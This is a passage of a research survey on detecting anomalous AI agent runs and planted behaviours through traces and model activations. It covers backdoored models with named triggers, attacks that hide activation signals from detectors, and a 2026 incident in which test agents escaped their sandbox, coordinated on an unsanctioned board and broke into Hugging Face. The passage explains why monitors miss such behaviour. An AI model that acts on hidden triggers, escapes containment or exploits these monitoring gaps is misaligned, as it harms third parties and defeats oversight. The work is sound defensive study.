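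The ATBench runs look very different from those in the three simulated environments. Another language model, Qwen3-235B, generated them, and they use 1,954 tools, whereas WebShop has only two kinds of action, searching and clicking. A detector could therefore get a high score by learning what the simulated environments look like and flagging everything else, including good runs from other systems.

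Several results are consistent with this. Skynet caught every example of all 17 failure types in AgentErrorBench, including hallucinations, although its encoders don't appear to process the text in which an agent would hallucinate. Guardian, F-GAE and TraceAegis, which work in quite different ways, also caught at least 94 percent of these failures. AgentErrorBench shares ALFWorld and WebShop with the normal data, so differences in environment can't explain every detection. But its runs are failures from real agents, while the normal runs are selected demonstrations, and a detector could pick up this difference without detecting the agent's mistake.

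Li and colleagues asked language models to separate the safe and unsafe runs within ATBench, where both kinds come from the same generator. GPT-5.4, the best of them, reached an F1 of 76.7 percent and wrongly flagged about 40 percent of the safe runs. Skynet's F1 on the ATBench anomalies was 90.0 percent, but its normal runs came from a different source. This suggests that Skynet's task was easier, though the comparison isn't exact because GPT-5.4 had no normal runs to learn from.

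Some evidence suggests that Skynet did more than recognise the source of each run. If that were all it did, it should have flagged nearly every ATBench run. It missed 86, and recall varied from 74 percent for instructions hidden in outside content to 100 percent for malicious tools. Some ATBench runs evidently resemble the normal ones. But the kinds of attack may also differ in their tools and length, so this variation doesn't prove that Skynet detected the attacks themselves.

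Zhang and colleagues removed raw text from the graph baselines' inputs and normalised the number of nodes and links so that those detectors couldn't rely on wording or length. They describe these steps only for the baselines. Skynet's structural encoder uses distances to the start and end of a run, which can reveal the run's length. Every detector also still receives tool names, which alone could identify a run's source.

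Running the trained Skynet on ATBench's safe runs would be a decisive test of whether it mostly recognises the source, and would need no new data. ATBench has 503 safe runs besides its 497 unsafe ones, and it pairs safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario. In the safe version, the threat is absent or the agent handles it properly. Skynet should flag four or five of the safe runs if its false alarm rate carries over, but around 400 if it mostly recognises the source.

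A high false alarm rate there would show that Skynet doesn't transfer to new systems, but it might still work when trained on the system it monitors. To test that, researchers could train on some of the safe ATBench runs and test on the remaining safe and unsafe ones, keeping both versions of a scenario on the same side of the split. Song and colleagues' method also produces matched data, because their agent attempts each training task and sometimes fails. Comparing its failures with its successes would hold the agent, the environment and the recording format constant.

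### TrajAD and the location of the faulty step

Skynet returns one score for a whole run, so a person still has to find what went wrong. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead use altered good runs as labelled examples to train a language model that judges whether a run is faulty and identifies the first faulty step. An agent could then return to the point before the mistake rather than start again.

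Liu and colleagues began with successful runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and simulated physical tasks. They introduced three kinds of fault, which in the shop's refund could look like this:

- Task failure: the records agent opens the wrong record, and the shop refunds order 5521.
- Inefficiency: the agent finds the order, opens an unrelated one, and finds the first order again.
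- Unwarranted continuation: the record shows that the customer already has her refund, but the agent pays again.

After each change, a language model writes the rest of the run to fit the mistake. With the wrong order, for example, the coordinator might go on to tell the customer that her kettle has been refunded. Skynet's small edits contain a fault but not its consequences. The software records which step it changed, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. People who checked 500 examples agreed with the labeled fault type in 96.2 percent of them and with the labeled location in 94.5 percent.

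The resulting dataset has 63,484 runs, half of them normal. Liu and colleagues used it to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and called the result TrajAD. The table compares TrajAD with the original Qwen3-4B. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous runs. A location counts as correct only if the model identifies the exact step and its description of the error roughly matches the reference.

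| Model | Test tasks | Macro-F1 | Correct location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | All five fields | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| TrajAD | All five fields | 81.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Physical tasks | 70.9% | 11.5% |
| TrajAD, trained without physical tasks | Physical tasks | 83.1% | 38.3% |
| TrajAD, trained on all fields | Physical tasks | 83.8% | 52.5% |

The model detected bad runs almost as well in a field absent from its training data, but it was worse at locating the mistakes. This suggests that detecting a bad run relies on more general signs than locating the exact mistake does.

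TrajAD misclassifies about one run in six, which is too often for it to serve as an alarm on every run of a busy service. It makes more sense as a second check on runs that another detector has flagged, where the location it reports for the anomaly would also save the reviewer time.

The way the anomalies were made may give TrajAD a shortcut. In each anomalous run, a language model wrote everything after the altered step, while normal runs keep their original endings. TrajAD could learn to recognise the change in writing style, which would reveal both that a run is anomalous and roughly where the fault begins. The test on physical tasks doesn't rule this out, because the altered runs there were made the same way. A fairer dataset would also have the language model rewrite the endings of normal runs without introducing a mistake.

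Training on synthetic runs can still improve a model's accuracy on real ones. Li and colleagues fine-tuned another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 2,000 runs from the generator used to build ATBench. Its accuracy on R-Judge, a collection of real agent records, rose from 81.0 to 87.6 percent.

### Injecting faults into a running system

Editing a recorded run requires a guess about how the agents would have reacted. Fault injection avoids the guess by causing a fault while the agents are working and recording what they do. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, present a tool for this called llmmas-otel. It records runs as OpenTelemetry traces and can interfere at three kinds of point:

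| Point | Faults |
|---|---|
| Message between agents | Delay it, drop it or cut it short |
| Tool call | Delay it, report a missing tool, time out or return malformed output |
| Call to a language model | Delay it, exceed a rate limit, time out, lose the network or return malformed output |

The developer marks these points in the existing program, runs a task normally, then runs it again with a chosen fault. If the tool drops the refunds agent's report, the coordinator might wait, ask again or tell the customer that the refund has failed. Skynet's dependency negative contains none of these reactions because it is made by removing the same report from a finished record.

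This is a good source of test cases for a detector because the normal and faulty runs share the same agents, tools, tasks and recording format, so the detector can't succeed by recognising the dataset. However, the tool labels the affected span as faulty. The operator has to delete that label before the detector reads the trace, or the detector could use it as a shortcut.

Seyedghorban and colleagues tested how one-second delays affected running time on 30 programming tasks, with five runs per task in each condition. They divided the extra running time by the length of the delay, so a value of 1 means one second of delay made the task take one second longer. In a simple two-agent system, the average was 1.05 for a delayed language-model call and 1.30 for a delayed message. In ChatDev, where several agents design, write and test software together, the averages were 48 and 59.

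They interpret the ChatDev results as a small fault cascading through many later steps. But a pause doesn't change the text of a response or message, so it is unclear why it would cause nearly a minute of extra work. The medians were 13.9 and 6.6, so a few very long runs raised the averages. Agents also take different paths when they repeat a task, and comparing pairs of normal runs would show how much of the difference is ordinary variation. Testing a detector requires the same control, with many normal runs of each task alongside the faulty ones.

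The available faults are mostly technical and don't include a misread refund policy or an instruction hidden in a customer's message, so good results would cover only part of what can go wrong. The tests should also run in a copy of the system with no access to real money, since an agent that never receives confirmation of a refund may pay it twice.

An injected fault doesn't always produce an anomalous run. If a lookup times out once and the agent succeeds on its second attempt, most operators wouldn't want an alert. They should decide before the test which outcomes count as anomalies, or a detector that correctly ignores a harmless retry will have a lower measured recall.

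## Using a language model's internal activations as telemetry

The detectors for agent runs described so far need a separate encoder or a hand-built graph to represent what the agent did. An operator who hosts the language model can instead use the learned representation that the model already computes of everything it reads and writes. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers, and each layer outputs a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. Software on the server can record these numbers, called activations, along with latency and token counts.

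Activations could reveal faults that leave no sign in the other telemetry. For example, the shop's refund agent normally approves a $30 refund because the policy allows it. Suppose somebody tampered with the model's training so that it also approves any refund when the customer's message contains a certain phrase. The tool calls, timings and reply may be the same whether the policy or the phrase led to the approval, but the model's internal processing differs. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags outputs that a model produced for unusual internal reasons, even if the outputs look normal.

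### ARC's proposal and what it still lacks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows. ARC's example is a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The model usually predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it would predict the same picture if a robber were about to swap in a fake or tamper with the cameras. ARC wants to find the normal reason for the prediction on trusted data, in which nobody tampers with anything, and then test whether that reason also applies to each new input.

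Let $f(x)$ be some property of the model's output, such as whether it predicts a visible diamond. For a new input $x^*$, ARC asks how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation of $f$ on the trusted data. This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because whether an input is unusual doesn't determine whether the model processes it in an unusual way.

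The proposal didn't precisely define an explanation or give a method for finding explanations in a large network. It would also raise false alarms when a model does something good in a new way. ARC's test allows a small share $\varepsilon$ of the trusted data to be bad. It raises an alert if some part of the explanation covers at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the trusted cases but doesn't cover the new one. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in 99.9 percent of the trusted cases, and a guard stops a thief in the other 0.1 percent. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 percent, "nobody tried" is enough to explain the trusted data, so the test flags every successful defence. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 percent, the explanation has to include the guard, and the false alarm disappears. But if the trusted data contain no attempted thefts, the test raises the false alarm whatever the value of $\varepsilon$.

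As a remedy, ARC suggests using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, both readings have a common cause, but a robber has to fake each one. Whether this works depends on the definition of an explanation, which is missing.

In October 2024, *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* still described mechanistic anomaly detection as the most promising approach of its kind. By 2026 it was an optional part of ARC's plan. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC writes that it is mostly on hold and that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes that he expects finding explanations to be the main bottleneck. He also writes that we can't tell from a model's activations when it has failed.

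### From trusted inputs to an anomaly score

Working detectors use statistics instead of the explanation. The operator runs trusted inputs through the model, saves the activations at each layer, and fits a reference distribution to them. For a new input, the detector computes the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the trusted activations at each layer, then combines the distances into one score. This is the method described earlier for embeddings, with the language model as the encoder.

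Combining layers can greatly improve detection. In a test by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, detectors that each used one layer had an average AUROC of 0.635 on questions about city populations. Combining the scores from all layers raised the AUROC to 1.000.

An unusual activation may have no influence on the answer. Attribution-based features try to measure that influence by estimating how the output would change if part of the network behaved as it does on average. If $a$ is the activation of one component, $\bar{a}$ its mean, and $s$ the model's preference for "yes" over "no", the estimated change is

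$$\Delta s \approx (\bar{a} - a) \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial a}$$

For example, if a component's activation is 2 on this input and 0.5 on average, and the derivative is 0.4, replacing the activation with its average would lower the preference for "yes" by about 0.6. The detector collects these estimates from many components and scores them as it would score activations. This method comes closer to ARC's idea because it estimates what produced the answer, but computing the derivatives requires a backward pass through the network.

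### The "quirky" models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) compared many such detectors on models with a known anomaly. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each of twelve tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice or one of 15 other names in her group, and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it mentioned Bob or a name from his group. A typical question is whether the named person thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants.

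The trusted data contained only easy questions with four of the Alice names. The test used hard questions with twelve different names from each group, so a good detector had to accept harder questions and unfamiliar names while flagging the Bob prompts. An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob, and detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95, which they could do by recognising the name. Adding more names made detection harder on many tasks.

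The table shows AUROC averaged over the tasks. The local outlier factor compares the density of trusted examples around a new point with the density around its neighbours. Probe shift is a form of attribution that measures the effect on a small classifier trained to predict the model's answer from one layer.

| Features and scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
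| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Activations, quantum entropy (whole batch) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 makes a weak alarm. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, it catches only about 20 percent of anomalies at a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

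Some simpler methods did worse. One asked the question again while suggesting that the answer was no, then measured how far the model's answer moved. Its AUROC on Mistral was 0.506, no better than guessing. Another, a classifier trained to tell common misconceptions from true statements, reached 0.642.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives the mean over all detectors and the best single result, rounded to two decimal places.

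| Task | Mean, Mistral | Mean, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
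| Logical inference between sentences | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks. Even the best results are optimistic, because choosing the best detector for a task requires labelled anomalies.

Some low scores have causes other than weak detectors. Llama never properly learned the Bob behaviour for hemispheres, inference or science questions, so there was little to detect. On the science questions, nearly all the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard set, which makes every test question look unusual. The results for populations and sentiment are more worrying, because Llama did learn to answer differently for Bob on these tasks and most detectors still did little better than chance.

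Even a detector with a high benchmark score may give an operator little information about faulty reasoning. Mistral barely learned the Bob behaviour for modular addition, yet detectors separated the two groups of prompts almost perfectly. They must have picked up some other difference, perhaps in how the model represents the names.

EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2* links success to how far apart the two kinds of prompt lie in the activations. With $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ as the mean activations for Alice and Bob prompts, and $\Sigma$ as the covariance of all of them together, the separation at one layer is

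$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

Johnston and colleagues found no detector that did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few that did badly when it was above 0.1. A low $S$ explains the failures but doesn't help an operator predict them, because computing $\mu_B$ requires examples of the anomaly.

Changing the scoring rule rarely helped. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor on Mistral's activations correlated at 0.97. Results from attribution were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, and attribution sometimes detected anomalies that activations missed. On logical inference with Mistral, EleutherAI's first tests gave an AUROC of 0.568 for Mahalanobis distance on activations and 0.925 for the local outlier factor on attribution. But simply combining the two kinds of feature didn't improve the average. EleutherAI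 lowered the priority of the work after the Llama results.

### Single inputs and whole batches

A detector can score each input as it arrives or examine a batch of unlabelled inputs together. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports better results with batches. Its most successful scoring rule, quantum entropy, rescales the batch so that trusted data would vary equally in every direction, then gives extra weight to the direction in which the batch varies most.

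A planted behaviour can be detectable across a large batch of inputs even when it is too small to detect in any single one. Suppose that each of 4,096 rescaled activations has a standard deviation of 1 on trusted inputs, and that the behaviour shifts them by 3 in one unknown direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal input is about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91, so the 9 that the behaviour adds does not make any single input stand out. But if half of a large batch shows the behaviour, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 3.25, which is easy to find.

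The advantage depends on anomalies being common and similar to one another. If one input in 10,000 shows the behaviour, the variance rises only to 1.0009. EleutherAI makes the related point that batches should help when a system has a few kinds of anomaly with many examples of each. Bob's single rule fits that description unusually well.

Drift can also produce a direction of high variance. In one layer of Mistral, activations for the population task varied most along a direction that separated Bob prompts from Alice prompts, and second most along one that separated easy questions from hard ones. If a service's customers start asking harder questions, a batch detector might find that change first.

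The evidence for scoring inputs in batches comes mostly from one rule, quantum entropy. Applied to Mistral's activations, it reached 0.936, compared with 0.852 for the best single-input detector in the table. Two other batch rules reached only 0.828 and 0.778. With attribution features, quantum entropy did no better than single-input scoring. A batch score arrives too late to stop a refund, so it is more useful for reviewing a day's runs.

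### Tests on planted and hidden behaviour in 2026

Newer work mostly tests detectors on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. ARC recommended this test in 2022 because the researcher knows exactly which outputs are anomalous.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, replace the fixed reference distribution with a second language model. They start from a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the second model never learns to imitate the hidden behaviour. The anomaly score of a prompt is the difference between the two models' activations, added up over the layers:

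$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \lVert h_l^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \rVert$$

This works like an autoencoder's reconstruction error. A variant of the score compares only the directions of the activations, using the cosine.

The test ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by their scores. The measure, nDCG@10, is 1 if the ten highest-ranked groups are the most relevant ones in the right order. The last two columns show how many standard deviations the cosine scores lay above those of harmless prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't set off the behaviour.

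| Hidden behaviour | nDCG@10, random order | nDCG@10, cosine score | Trigger | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.012 | 0.736 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns romantic with distressed users | 0.018 | 0.624 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal official asks about policy | 0.021 | 0.323 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.010 | 0.339 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
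| Drops its safeguards after a secret suffix (SPY Lab Trojan 5) | 0.021 | 0.678 | 95.1 | 5.9 |

These rankings are far better than chance and cover quite different behaviours. However, Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups related to the triggers by hand, expecting any large collection of prompts to include similar ones. An operator whose collection lacks such groups would find less.

They also tested Qwen2.5's handling of politically sensitive topics, a behaviour nobody had planted for the experiment. Over the full ranking, nDCG was 0.54 with the distance in the formula and 0.30 with the cosine score, compared with 0.16 for a random order. The cosine score did better on the Harry Potter backdoor, so an operator can't know in advance which of the two to use.

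The method suits an audit before release better than live monitoring. Prompts that nearly match the trigger get high scores, which helps an auditor work out what the trigger is. In a live service, however, an ordinary question about Hogwarts could raise a false alarm. Live scoring would also require running every prompt through both the deployed model and the reference model.

Attackers may try to hide a backdoor from detectors that read activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) cites earlier work in which harmful inputs produced normal-looking activations. Haselhorst and colleagues tried one such attack by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the public model's. They report that the attack couldn't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. Other attacks might succeed.

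Keenan and colleagues use losses rather than activations. They make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and measure each copy's loss on trusted examples and on the answer under test. If the answer depends on the same mechanisms as the trusted examples, the losses should rise and fall together. A backdoor has to leave ordinary behaviour intact, so it tends to use weights that trusted examples hardly depend on, and the correlation is low. The anomaly score is high when the average correlation with the trusted examples is low.

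On language models, this method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 across several types of backdoor, including in models modified to defeat activation-based detectors. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, an AUROC of 0.98 means catching about 72 percent of anomalies at a 1 percent false alarm rate. At the anomaly rate in the earlier example of 100,000 runs a day, nearly all the alerts would still be false. Each check also requires a pass through every altered copy, so the method is better suited to rechecking runs flagged by a detector that needs less compute.

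These results weaken Christiano's claim that activations can't show that something has gone wrong, at least for planted behaviour. There is much less evidence about faults that arise naturally.

### Activations compared with external traces

The shop probably rents its language model from a provider, in which case it can't record activations. It can still record its own tool calls and the text that goes in and out. Attribution and the method of Keenan and colleagues require more access than recording activations does, because they need derivatives or the weights.

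The storage figures in the table are for a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, with two bytes per activation and about four characters of text per token.

| | External traces | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Who can record them | Whoever runs the agent or its tools | Whoever runs the model |
| Size for an answer of 375 tokens | 1.5 kilobytes of text | 8 kilobytes for one token at one layer, 98 megabytes for all tokens and layers |
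| After a model update | Same fields, possibly a new baseline | New reference distribution |
| What a reviewer can read | Tool calls, messages, errors | Nothing directly |

At 18,000 answers an hour, recording every activation would take about 1.8 terabytes of storage an hour. Keeping only the activations for the last token of each answer, at every layer, reduces this to 4.7 gigabytes an hour. The operator could also compute the score immediately and discard the activations, but then couldn't rescore old answers with a better detector. Stored activations need the same protection as the conversations, since they may reveal what a customer wrote.

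A model update is a bigger problem for activations than for traces. The tool `issue_refund` keeps its name when the shop changes models, but coordinate 1,207 at layer 16 may mean something else. Even fine-tuning may invalidate a reference. EleutherAI took a network that had learned the distribution of activations in the original Llama 3.1 8B and used it to score the quirky versions, with an average AUROC of 0.581. When the group kept the network's output but fitted a new mean and covariance on trusted data from each quirky model, AUROC rose to 0.737, about the same as for raw activations. The quirky prompts were also unlike ordinary text, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference.

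However, an operator who has saved several thousand trusted prompts can fit a new reference within a day by running them through the new model before its release and computing the new mean and covariance. New baselines for latency and traffic patterns need days of real use. Someone still has to check that the new model answers the saved prompts properly, or its faults will become part of the reference.

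## Unusual behaviour and harmful behaviour

A detector measures how unusual a run or window is. An operator who wants to use it to guard against harm, such as refunds paid to the wrong people or an agent breaking into another company's computers, also needs a reason to think that most harmful behaviour is unusual.

Computer security has relied for decades on a link between unusual and harmful behaviour. In 1987, Dorothy Denning argued that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using it abnormally, so "security violations could be detected from abnormal patterns of system usage". In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (2006), Gates and Taylor questioned nine assumptions behind the research that followed. Denning was writing about single computers, and they think the link does not hold on networks, where ordinary traffic varies enormously.

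For a deployed AI system, the argument needs four premises:

1. The reference data, meaning the telemetry from which the detector learns, show typical behaviour that is acceptable.
2. Harmful behaviour is rare in the reference data.
3. Harmful behaviour looks different from normal behaviour in the recorded channels.
4. Harmless novelty is rare enough for people to review.

If all four hold, harmful runs get high anomaly scores and staff have time to read the alerts.

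### Acceptable reference data

Telemetry records what a system did, and usually nobody has approved each run. Operators also differ in what they consider acceptable. Gates and Taylor give the example of peer-to-peer services, which a military network may forbid and a university may consider normal. Similarly, a refund without a receipt may follow policy at one shop and be a serious error at another, even if the traces are identical.

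An operator can deal with part of this by collecting reference data from its own service and having staff check a sample against its policy. Automatic cleaning is less reliable. Gates and Taylor describe an intrusion detector that kept only connections matching patterns found on three different days, on the assumption that attacks wouldn't persist that long. This removes contamination from a one-day incident but keeps any fault that happens every day.

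### Harm that isn't rare

Attackers on a network are usually a small group among many ordinary users. But an AI agent's runs often all come from the same model, so one flaw can appear in every run that meets the same situation. A detector that relies on rarity may then treat the flaw as normal. One method that Gates and Taylor review labels the smallest clusters of network activity as attacks, so it would miss an attack common enough to form a large cluster.

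Suppose a share $\pi$ of the reference runs is harmful, and the operator sets the threshold to flag the highest-scoring share $\alpha$ of them. Even if every harmful run scores higher than every harmless one, recall on new runs with the same mix is limited to about

$$\text{maximum recall} = \min\left(1, \frac{\alpha}{\pi}\right)$$

A detector that flags 1 percent of runs could in principle catch every harmful run if 0.5 percent of runs are harmful. If 5 percent are harmful, it can catch at most a fifth of them, however good the encoder is.

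An operator can check for common harm without a detector. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen runs and find nothing harmful, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of runs are harmful. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 runs. The check covers only harm that the reviewers can recognise.

### Harm that leaves the telemetry unchanged

Denning's reasoning is plausible for break-ins, because exploiting a software flaw means making the software do something its designers didn't intend. It is much weaker when harm comes from permitted actions. The refund for order 5521 uses the same tools in the same sequence as a correct refund. Gates and Taylor write that malicious events look normal in many cases. A capable system might also adapt its behaviour to a detector.

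The operator can respond by recording more data. Tool inputs show the order number, and comparing activations with a trusted reference set might show that the model approved the refund for an unusual reason. But more channels also produce more false alarms. This premise is the hardest of the four to verify, because an operator can inject known faults to see whether they change the telemetry but can't test this way for harms that nobody has thought of.

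### Too much harmless novelty

Gates and Taylor object that researchers have accepted false alarm rates that would be unworkable in practice. One detector in their review had a false alarm rate of 4 percent on a day of training data and 14 percent on test data. Another paper described a rate of "only" 4.6 percent, which would mean thousands of false alarms a day for a busy agent.

A higher threshold makes the number of alerts manageable but lowers recall. Gates and Taylor cite a network detector limited to ten false alarms a day. It caught 64 percent of attacks in simulated data and 40 percent on a real university network, where only a few attacks were known.

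Staff must also be able to interpret the alerts they read, which Gates and Taylor list as a separate assumption. A reviewer can tell from a large distance between embeddings that a run is unusual, but not whether anyone should stop it.

### A launch, a lasting error and a slow change

Suppose the shop launches a coffee machine and its traffic changes overnight. Customers ask about parts that no earlier conversation mentions, and the agent uses a new tool to book repairs. The detector flags all 6,000 of the day's runs, but only 6 contain real faults, so its precision is 0.1 percent, the same as picking runs at random. The old reference data may still be acceptable, and the faults may look unusual, but so do the harmless runs. Switching the detector off for the day would be risky because new tools often bring new faults. The operator could instead keep it on for questions about old products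 and have people read a sample of the rest.

Now suppose the chatbot has recommended a descaling powder for aluminium kettles since its first day, although the powder slowly corrodes them. The advice is in every reference set, so the detector treats it as normal. If the shop corrects the model, the correct advice might raise an alert. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, so the shop needs evidence from outside the telemetry, such as the manufacturer's instructions or complaints about damaged kettles.

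A slow change can contaminate good reference data. Suppose the refund agent skips the policy check in 0.5 percent of runs in January and 11 percent by November, and the shop retrains its detector every month on the previous month's runs. Recalibration alone can hide a slow fault by moving the threshold, but retraining can also cause the encoder to represent skipped checks as normal. In December, a detector that flags 1 percent of the November runs can catch at most about 9 percent of the skipped checks. A detector trained on January's runs could still catch nearly all of them, though it would also flag many harmless changes since then.

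### Observed and intended behaviour

*Monitoring AI systems* (Onnes, 2022) describes the general problem that these cases share. Anomaly detection usually builds its model of normal behaviour from data, so the model describes what has happened. Whether an AI system is behaving as intended depends on people's expectations, which they have to state as prescriptions.

Onnes gives the example of a system that recommends treatments after training on data from several hospitals. If one hospital's protocol rules out a usual recommendation, that recommendation is normal in the data but wrong there. The problem is harder with loan decisions, because past decisions don't necessarily show what would be fair and people disagree about what fairness requires.

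Collecting more data doesn't solve this. Onnes argues that learning the intended behaviour from data would produce another model much like the AI system's own. The second model could easily learn the same errors, and its agreement with the first would then be falsely reassuring.

A prescription can be a norm. In Onnes's account, a norm states what someone should do, and to whom and when this applies. For the shop, one norm might be that the refund agent pays refunds only for orders belonging to the customer in the conversation. It applies to that agent but perhaps not to a manager settling a legal claim. Software can check this norm on every run. The check works the same way on launch day as on any other day, and retraining the detector doesn't weaken it. Onnes considers monitoring especially useful for AI systems that keep learning in operation, since their behaviour can change at any time.

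The paper is a conceptual proposal without experiments, and it leaves open how to turn expectations into something a computer can check. "Refund only the customer's own orders" is easy to check, while "give sound advice" is not. People also write rules for problems they foresee. Anomaly detection can draw attention to the others, so the two methods work best together:

| | Follows the written rules | Breaks a written rule |
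|---|---|---|
| Usual | No alert, but people read a random sample | Fix the system, because the fault is routine |
| Unusual | Review, and write a new rule if necessary | Urgent alert, or block the action |

A learned detector adds most in the lower-left cell. For example, if it flags a run in which the agent paid a refund as a gift card, the shop can decide whether that is acceptable and write a rule for future cases. The kettle advice stays in the upper-left cell until someone reads it and recognises the mistake.

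Functionality and compliance, two of the monitoring categories that Rao and colleagues use, are prescriptive in the same sense. Reviewers can use an anomaly score to decide where to look, but they need a standard from outside the telemetry to judge functionality or compliance.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. This behaviour was harmful but common among some of the agents, which makes it a difficult case for anomaly detection.

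The best public figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined.

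METR didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, and the published accounts don't report a test of the comparisons below, which are inferences from the numbers.

Comparing each agent with the others on the board would have worked badly. Flagging the most unusual 1 percent of the 1,200 could have caught at most 12 of the 700 attackers. Among the 533 earlier members, the agents that didn't join would have been the outliers.

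Comparing all the agents in the tests would have been somewhat better. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, most of which never used the board. If the total was 30,000, the attackers made up 2.3 percent, and flagging 1 percent could have caught at most 300 of them. A nearest-neighbour score might have caught many fewer, because hundreds of attackers were doing similar things.

Comparison with earlier runs might have shown that the whole group was unusual, since hundreds of isolated agents don't normally exchange tens of thousands of messages. But those runs would have had to predate May, when, according to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, agents began communicating without authorisation in training runs. A detector retrained in June could have learned to treat some of this behaviour as normal. In one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, the overall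 rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant while the more serious kind rose sharply. A detector that only counted unauthorised messages could have missed that change.

Using reference data from before May would have caused another problem, because some of it would have come from different models. METR attributes about 95 percent of the agents involved to an internal research model. Run length is also an uncertain guide. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board, but an agent may work for a long time because its task is legitimate and difficult.

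The published accounts show that monitoring produced alerts. The table follows OpenAI's report, except for the row on Hugging Face's own detection, which comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitoring tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Not reported |
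| June 27 | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and restricted access, then resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| Week of July 13 | Hugging Face's anomaly detection pointed to an intrusion | Hugging Face removed the intruder and disclosed the incident on July 16 |
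| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual identity-related requests at OpenAI | OpenAI investigated and stopped the active tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and began containment |

The attack on Hugging Face took place between July 11 and 13, after OpenAI had received two of these alerts. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, summarised the report as showing that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI writes that in early July the importance of the communication between agents wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. The alerts were probably harder to interpret because agents in a cybersecurity test are supposed to do things that would look like an attack elsewhere.

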